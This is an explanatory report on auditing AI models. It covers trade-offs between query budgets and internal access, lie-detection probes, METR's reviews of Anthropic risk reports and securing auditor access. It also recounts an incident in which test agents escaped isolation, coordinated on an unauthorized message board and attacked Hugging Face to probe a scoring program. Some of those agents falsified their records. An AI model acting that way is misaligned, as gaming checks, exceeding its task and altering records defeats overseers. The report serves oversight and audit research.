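Auditors who want to see a model's internals usually have to negotiate for access, because developers worry about their trade secrets and their users' private data. Goyal and colleagues argue that the negotiators overlook two other resources: the number of queries an auditor can send, and the computing power the auditor has for analysing the answers. A developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals might agree to thirty times as many queries instead. Whether the auditor should accept depends on what the auditor is trying to find out, and Goyal and colleagues measured the trade-off for three tasks.

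### How to measure the exchange

The researcher first chooses a property to audit, such as how differently a model treats two groups, and a way to score estimates of it. A small neural network, called the probe, stands in for the auditor. The researcher gives it only what an auditor would be allowed to see and trains it to estimate the property, using examples with known answers. The researcher then scores the probe's estimates on new examples.

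The researcher then varies access, data and computing power. Access starts with the model's output alone, then adds raw scores or token probabilities, and then the activations of hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the layer nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters the probe learns. Goyal and colleagues trained 64 probes for every combination of the three, varying the random starting point and the draw of data.

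A researcher can plot the number of queries against the level of access and draw a line through the combinations that score equally well. If one line runs from "many queries, little access" to "few queries, much access", an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries. If no number of queries reaches the desired score without access to the model's internals, more queries cannot replace that access.

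Only someone with complete access can carry out this procedure, so it is a tool for researchers, who hope the patterns will hold in real audits. The scores are also lower bounds, since a better probe or a different method might score higher with the same resources.

The fairness task uses the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the errors. If the true gaps for two models are 0.10 and 0.20, and the probe estimates 0.13 and 0.19, the errors are 0.03 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.02. The other two tasks use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a lie detector, this is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector below 0.5 tends to give honest replies higher suspicion scores than lies.

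### Fairness gaps

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. Each took five numbers as input, one of which marked group membership, and answered yes or no. The training rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, so the gap between the groups' rates of "yes" varied widely. The probe estimated this gap using between 4 and 100 queries to a classifier, half from each group.

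For probes with at least 10,000 learned parameters, more queries reduced the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and an auditor with black-box access can already see those outputs.

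The classifiers were tiny, but the same reasoning applies to a large model that gives yes-or-no answers. The result for probe size may not apply as well, because the probes were trained on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps. A real auditor would normally just count the answers and subtract one rate from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

### How many queries a fairness audit needs

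Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the CVs of real applicants and asks whether to invite each one to an interview. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) defines the demographic parity gap as one group's rate of positive answers minus the other's, and notes that auditors have to estimate it from a finite sample. With *n* randomly chosen applicants from each group, and true rates of *p₁* and *p₂*, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

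margin = 1.96 × √( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n* )

When both rates are near 50 per cent, each *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, and the formula rearranges to:

*n* = 0.5 × 1.96² ÷ margin²

For a margin of 0.02, or two percentage points, the auditor needs about 4,800 queries per group, or 9,600 in total. Halving the margin to 0.01 quadruples the number to about 19,200 per group. If both rates are near 5 per cent, about 900 queries per group are enough for a margin of 0.02, but two points is then a large error compared with the rates.

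A developer's rate limit can therefore determine whether a fairness audit is worth doing. At 500 requests a day, 9,600 queries take 20 days. An auditor with only five days could send 2,500 queries, and the margin of error would be about 0.04, too wide to distinguish a gap of 0.03 from no gap.

One way to manage with fewer queries is to use paired prompts that differ only in the detail signalling the applicant's group. If the answer changes in 10 per cent of pairs, about 960 pairs give a margin of error of 0.02. But this measures only the effect of that detail. It would miss, for example, a model that marks applicants down for career breaks, if such breaks are more common in one group.

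The auditor can also choose new queries based on earlier answers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began the study of such methods for demographic parity, and *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to language models. Its method trains two stand-in models that both roughly match the answers so far, one with the largest fairness gap compatible with those answers and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the inputs on which the two stand-ins disagree most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

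On a hate speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased, this method reached an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling within groups. On GPT-4.1-mini, judging professions from biographies, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the advantage on the biographies was smaller, with 148 queries instead of 212. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 4,800 above, because Hartmann and colleagues measured a gap in AUROC between groups and used average error, not a 95 per cent margin. The results still show that an auditor can reduce the number of queries by using computing power on the stand-in models.

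Auditors could also pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that each auditor query the model separately and share only summary totals. Eight auditors with 1,200 queries each would have 9,600 in total, and their combined sample might represent the public better than any single auditor's sample.

The auditor also needs suitable inputs to send. The best data are often records of how a system treated real people, and mathbabe's *black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a practising auditor, reports using all the historical data that companies or regulators could supply. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that organisations hesitate to disclose such records because of privacy law, secrecy and commercial interests. If an auditor accepts more data instead of access to internals, the developer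 may control that data too.

### Swapped answers

In the second task, the probe had to tell a model's real responses from ones that a cheating developer had swapped in. For example, if a lender's model rejects an applicant, the developer might report the acceptance that the model gave to a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found a closely matching query that received the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

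With only yes-or-no answers, the probes stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 (chance level) regardless of their size or the number of queries, because a single "yes" reveals nothing about the input that produced it. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, access to raw scores raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, adding the middle layer changed almost nothing, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05, probably because that layer keeps details of the input that later layers discard. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

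The average gains add up to a score of only about 0.69, though the averages include probes trained on a single query per classifier. The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant where the substitutes were not matched for confidence, they tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, and access to the raw score was enough for nearly perfect detection.

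An auditor who holds the weights would not need such a probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare answers. The experiment is more relevant to auditors who study a model through the developer's servers, as in the "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues describe. The developer might also falsify the activations in that case. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a "no" to a "yes", but did not test it.

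### Lies by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies and honest replies. The system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city." A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes had access to the user's message and the reply but not the system prompt, and the test statements were not in the probes' training data.

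The largest probes reached an average AUROC of 0.86 with 3,000 transcripts and only the text of the replies. Adding a summary of the token probabilities raised this to 0.90. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output as well raised it to 0.98, and even 100 transcripts were then enough for 0.92. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
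|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not, on average, make up for a lack of access. But on Gemma, extra transcripts helped as much as access to the hidden layer, and on Mistral they helped more. Without Qwen, the averages for the two options would be almost the same. A rule that set the necessary access by testing one model could easily be wrong for another.

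The comparison is also rather unfair to black-box methods. The probes used only counts of the word pieces in each message, so they could not determine whether Bishkek is a city. A real auditor could ask a capable language model to read the transcripts. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Liars' Bench study, a language model acting as judge was the strongest detector overall, although it could not detect lies about what the tested model knew. The lower bound is therefore probably further from the truth for auditors without access to the model's internals than for those with it. In the auditing games, too, well-designed prompting did better than most interpretability tools.

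Probe size made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, did about as well as the best neural probes. But even the largest probes had only about 30,000 learned parameters for each level of access, which is tiny by current standards. The finding also doesn't show that audits in general need little computing power, because measuring what a model can do requires running the model itself, and setting the token limit too low can hide part of its ability.

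### Lies of a new kind

Auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie a model might tell, so Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, on other parts of Liars' Bench. With 3,000 transcripts and access to all the hidden layers studied, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new kinds.

| New kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
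| The model misdescribes its own character | 0.81 | no data | no data | 0.79 |
| The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | no data |
| The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | no data |

Some of the better scores may reflect how replies are worded more than whether they are lies. When Goyal and colleagues kept only the replies that denied knowledge, so that lies and honest replies had similar wording, Qwen's score on the second kind of lie fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether Llama's reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 on that part of the benchmark, without using the activations. An auditor who saw only the headline score could wrongly conclude that a detector was identifying lies when it was responding to the words "I don't know".

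More data often made probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies. As the number of transcripts rose from 100 to 3,000, probes with access to hidden layers got better at detecting familiar lies, but their average score on new ones fell by 0.015 to 0.028. The change varied a lot across models and types of lie. Mistral's score on wrong answers to hazardous questions fell by 0.157, while Gemma's on false self-descriptions rose by 0.072. More access also lowered some scores. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, Llama's probes scored 0.57 with token probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47. Access generally helped on the other new lies. Larger probes gained 0.03 on average.

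A plausible explanation is overfitting. In the training transcripts, a model lied because it was instructed to, and its activations may contain signs of that instruction. A probe given more of the activations can learn these signs better, but they are useless when a model lies for another reason. Llama's smallest drop was on false self-descriptions, where the system prompt could also include an instruction to lie.

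Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) also support this finding in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained six types of probe on Mistral's activations and tested them on four kinds of lie that were not in the training data. The probes' average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the kind of lie it was tested on. More complex probes did better only in some cases.

A detector with a good AUROC may still not be good enough for an audit. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks replies, but an auditor also has to choose a score above which to flag a reply. Al Zami and colleagues set this threshold so that each detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest answers. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any model.

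Variety in the training data may help more than quantity. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, extra transcripts soon added only new conversations containing the same statements. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 28 varied families of falsehood and found that more of this data improved detection in settings absent from the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each kind could improve it by up to 0.108. An auditor with a specific worry can therefore do better than one who looks for lies in general. In both cases, the auditor should test the probe on whole categories of lies absent from its training data, because a score of 0.99 on familiar categories is a poor guide to how it will perform.

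### What an auditor should ask for

Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules set access, data and computing power together for each purpose. The fairness result gives the clearest guidance, which is that an auditor measuring a gap in a chatbot's decisions should ask for a high rate limit and representative data before asking for access to the model's internals. This is encouraging for the outside researchers who do much of the work on bias, since they seldom have privileged access.

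The case for accepting less access is much weaker when the developer might falsify the answers, because no number of yes-or-no answers revealed the swaps. For detecting lies, one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit on three of the four models, so an auditor might accept access to only that layer. But that result comes from benchmarks in which models lied mostly because they were instructed to. A model that deceives to protect a goal of its own could have quite different internal activity, and the drop to 0.67 is a reason to expect detection to be less reliable.

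A developer could also misuse these results to argue that auditors need only part of the model and many queries. Goyal and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, training data, internal documents or logs of real use, and they did not let the auditor adapt queries to earlier answers. The omission of fine-tuning matters because it was the method that worked best in the sandbagging game. The study also did not vary time, which can limit an audit as much as access does. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had six days at OpenAI's offices.

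## What must auditors see besides the model?

Auditors need to see the developer's records and interview its staff. Even with full access to a model's internals, they can't learn from them whether anyone warned against its release, or whether the developer reran a test after a worrying result and reported only the better one.

### What each kind of record can show

| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
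|---|---|
| Training data | whether it includes test questions (contamination) or unlawful material, such as sexual images of children |
| Training settings and rewards | which behaviour the training encouraged |
| Internal test results | whether the published summary matches the full results |
| Safety case | whether the conclusion follows from the evidence |
| Monitoring logs | what the model did in use |
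| Compute records | whether the company has left out any training runs or deployments |
| Decision records | who approved a release and what they knew |
| Staff interviews | whether people followed the written procedures, and what nobody wrote down |

An auditor can check for contamination by searching the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. A match is good evidence that the model saw the question during training. Finding no match is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the data may contain a translated or reworded version of the question.

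The rewards matter because they can teach a model behaviour its developers never meant to encourage. Anthropic scanned the environments (simulated tasks with scoring rules) in which it trained Claude Opus 4.6 for incentives to seek power. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) at first objected that the company had given too little information about this scan. Anthropic then privately sent more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments, which staff had checked by hand. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

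Training settings also affect how far an auditor can rely on a model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down and still act on them. The chain of thought would then look clean, and only the developer would know why. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) requests more detail from Anthropic on this and other points.

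A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is close to this form. It rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

An auditor can check the evidence for each claim in a safety case and how the claims combine. Suppose a developer estimates a 5 per cent chance that its model has hidden harmful goals, and a 10 per cent chance that its monitoring would miss sabotage. If the two are independent, the chance of undetected sabotage is 0.5 per cent. But a model that can hide its goals from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If the monitoring would miss such a model's sabotage 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 4 per cent.

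Monitoring logs are only as reliable as the monitors that produce them. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophe from its own models. These reviews show in unusual detail what an outsider can check mainly from documents, although METR also drew on its own tests of the models.

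The earliest of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's critical review of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold.

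METR then asked Anthropic to confirm, in an "assurance checklist", assumptions on which METR expected its verdict to depend. METR followed up on some of the answers in writing and in calls with staff. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. The public can see the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

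Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its planned redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic would redact and why, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable. The only redacted details that were material to METR's judgement were about how much the models differed from one another. At METR's suggestion, the public version said that Anthropic had shared those details.

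METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought this might not hold for simple thoughts, such as noticing a test, which a model may not need to write out. The published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17 in an earlier version, because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and answered others privately. Part of the review's value was therefore in changes that readers never saw.

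In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. This was partly because the model may have known it was being tested and partly because the tests had missed some misaligned behaviour.

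The private answers did not always help Anthropic's case. The company had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. After learning privately how the training had changed and running its own tests, METR thought the models might differ too much for that argument to hold. Anthropic also told METR that one of its own experiments, on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological flaws and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried about undetected flaws in the other experiments.

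### The survey of sixteen staff

METR most strongly criticized a separate part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top of most relevant tests.

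METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey's questions, which Anthropic had shared privately. The most important one asked whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have chosen the most reassuring answer.

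Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people whose answers suggested low risk, and then reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those exchanges. METR also thought the survey's wording might nudge staff towards low answers, because the title described it as a survey about the danger threshold and it asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

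The argument also had gaps that a better survey would not have filled. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing for this.

METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any reports of it automating a key field. An auditor working before release would not have had the evidence from public use. METR published an updated review alongside the original, anticipating a correction to the miscount, but kept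 its objections to the survey and the argument.

Before METR published this criticism, Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, a general right to veto publication, but it used neither.

Anthropic still had both rights in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of its August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again made no redactions.

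METR had much more evidence for its November review, which was part of an assessment with access closer to an employee's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but readers could check less of the evidence themselves.

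### Four companies in one assessment

METR tried a different process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its confidential information could be made public. METR then wrote a joint report without giving any company the right to approve it.

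This gave METR more editorial freedom than the early reviews of Anthropic's reports did. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is.

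Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. It did not tell readers that it had removed some details supporting its main claims. It also admits that, because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. An auditor with a legal right to the same records would have less reason to accommodate the companies.

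### The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face

An audit after an incident has to establish what the system did, and records are usually the main evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. During the tests, AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was the main cause, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

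On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues note that this was the only outside investigation. California's incident-reporting law did not apply. The investigators had two days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

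The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI was using them internally or only testing them
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the behaviour

OpenAI asked the investigators to address the last question. This was reasonable, since some of the exercises were accidentally impossible, but that question was also the most likely to shift blame from the models to the test. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not cover anything after 13 July, although agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems.

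METR received about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each dataset.

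The transcripts were far too long for three people to read. A single transcript of three million tokens would take well over 100 hours at 250 words a minute, and many were longer. So the investigators had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had used the message board. METR found the agents often unreliable and expects that they made errors nobody caught.

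Even so, METR found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible exercises and were looking for a way to get a passing score. They soon found a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check that the agents were trying to get around.

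Hugging Face's own records could hardly have revealed this motive, since they would show only what the intruders did. The raw chain of thought also showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents successfully falsified their own records, though all the falsifications METR found were small experiments.

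OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report included more than 100 quotations from the chain of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say they noted in the text anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they did not want to deter other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions.

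### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal on how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The table compares the access the proposal called for, as listed by The Decoder, with what the investigators had at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
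| complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| staff interviews | conversations with nine researchers |
| AI-assisted searches of the training data for similar incidents | outside the agreed questions |
| for the deepest investigations, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | outside the agreed questions |

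The investigators had nearly all the access to transcripts and interviews that METR's proposal called for, so they could reconstruct the events in detail. They could not say whether the main model would do the same again, whether it would do something worse in other circumstances, or how its training had produced the behaviour. A developer needs this information to prevent a repeat, and outsiders need it to judge whether the remedy is likely to work. The proposal allowed for narrower first investigations that quickly give the public basic facts, and the OpenAI investigation fits that description. Goyal and colleagues' account suggests that no outside investigation of the remaining questions had followed by late November.

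### Preserving the evidence

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence first after an incident. A model's activations and the text it is currently processing may vanish within moments. Logs last longer, and saved weights and training records last longest but are often the hardest for an outsider to obtain.

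Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be tampered training data, a false entry in the database that the assistant consults, or an update to the model. The firm can compare its logs, instructions and database entries, but cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether the training data was at fault. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers must infer the cause with much less confidence. They found no standard procedure for a developer to hand over evidence in such a case, and no established way to prove which version of a model was running at the time.

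OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held it, so they could have altered or deleted messages. METR thinks this unlikely, because it saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but it cannot rule out tampering. Auditors usually worry that a developer might alter the logs, but here the agents under investigation might have done it. In October 2026 METR called on developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

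### How far can an auditor trust documents?

The main weakness of documents is that the developer chooses which ones the auditor sees. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability with ten sets of tools, gets scores between 12 and 40 per cent, and writes a report only on the set-up that scored 12. Every sentence in the report could be true. The auditor could ask for the other nine results only after learning that they existed, perhaps from compute records or a conversation with an engineer.

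A developer's selection of evidence can mislead auditors even when the developer is trying to help. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of a break-in. Such a search tends to leave out agents that saw the message board and did nothing wrong. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the set, and for the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and discovered only then that it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of their work.

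METR also tested how complete the larger set was. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its set produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, and because the investigators chose the sample themselves. The check can't detect messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, and METR found that a small minority used other channels.

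Auditors can also check a developer's account against records held by someone else. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack was on 13 July. Hugging Face, which had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, reported cutting off the intruders that day, and the transcripts were consistent with both accounts.

Most of what a developer tells an auditor has no such counterpart. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its account of its training methods or of its talks with the five survey respondents. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a file is altered, can prove that a document hasn't changed since the developer made the hash. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include hashing among the ways to preserve weights and datasets, but a hash can't show that a record was accurate or complete in the first place. Written assurances help in a different way, by committing a named company to a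 specific statement that would be harder to explain away if it proved false.

Documents are therefore better for exposing a weak safety argument than for confirming a strong one. METR needed only the survey's questions and a few facts about the answers to show that the survey could not support Anthropic's conclusion. It needed its own tests and months of public use before it could agree that the risk was very low.

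## How can access be given without exposing secrets or creating new risks?

Developers have good reasons to refuse some of what auditors ask for. The weights of a leading model are very expensive to produce. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot undo the theft. A rival can also copy much of a model without its weights by training a cheaper model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. Access to the raw chain of thought makes distillation easier because it contains the steps that led to each answer.

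Training methods can be trade secrets, and logs of real use contain people's medical, legal and personal questions. Auditors also change jobs, so someone who learns how one company trains its models may work for a competitor a year later.

| What the auditor gets | Main risk |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | little beyond what any customer could do |
| A model with its safeguards off | misuse, especially if someone steals the auditor's login |
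| Raw chain of thought in bulk | a rival trains on it |
| Activations and gradients | reverse engineering |
| A copy of the weights | theft of the whole model |
| Training data and user logs | loss of trade secrets and of users' privacy |
| Documents and interviews | trade secrets reach a rival |

These objections therefore apply to some requests much more than to others. Fear of losing its weights gives a developer no reason to refuse a fairness auditor a higher query limit. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. They call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim is plausible for fairness gaps, which an auditor can measure from outputs, but not for backdoors.

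Other industries let outsiders see valuable secrets. Apollo Research, which wants third parties to assess training runs, argues that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle comparably valuable information, according to MINT, a research site that covers AI oversight.

### Contracts, rooms and separate teams

A confidentiality contract is the simplest safeguard. It deters deliberate leaks, but it cannot prevent accidental leaks or theft. A developer would also struggle to prove that a rival's new training method came from a former auditor. Contracts can also restrict what auditors publish.

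Auditors need protection too, because a developer that sees their test questions might train on them. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that contracts and "zero-logging" rules, under which the developer does not store prompts, have long kept outside tests confidential. But evaluators have to trust the developer to follow those rules and avoid accidental leaks into later training data.

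On-site access makes copying harder because auditors read the material in the developer's offices or on laptops the developer controls, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Auditors can still remember what they read. The developer also decides which tools they have and may be able to see what they search for.

An auditor can also limit how many of its own staff know a secret. METR (2026) assigns information to six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone calls it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who also knows which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as calendar entries on meeting-room screens, bets on public prediction markets, and confirming that METR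 does not have access to something.

These rules reduce the number of people who could leak a secret, but they don't stop an evaluator from joining a rival developer. A contract could require a waiting period, but that would make evaluation jobs less attractive.

### Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines

With "de facto white-box" access, auditors send code to run on the model on the developer's servers and get back only the results, not the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists security and confidentiality among the key challenges for external evaluations that go beyond querying the model. One safeguard is to limit how much data can leave the servers.

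Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1,000 GB, and the developer limits exports to 1 GB per day. Copying the weights would take almost three years. But the limit also restricts honest auditors. If each token produces 8,000 activations of two bytes in one layer, the activations for ten million tokens come to 160 GB, which would take 160 days to export. The auditor should therefore run the probe on the developer's servers and export only its scores, which would total 20 MB at two bytes per token.

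The export limit protects text much less than it protects weights, because text takes up so little space. A hundred million tokens of chain of thought fit into about 0.4 GB, and a description of a valuable training method might fit on one page. According to MINT, Apollo proposes this combination of developer-controlled machines and limited exports for raw chains of thought. The limit would have to be much tighter than one that protects only the weights.

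The developer can still see the auditor's secret test questions and code, and could falsify the results, as in the experiment with swapped answers. The developer also has to check the auditor's code for attempts to smuggle out the weights, which takes time.

### Confidential computing

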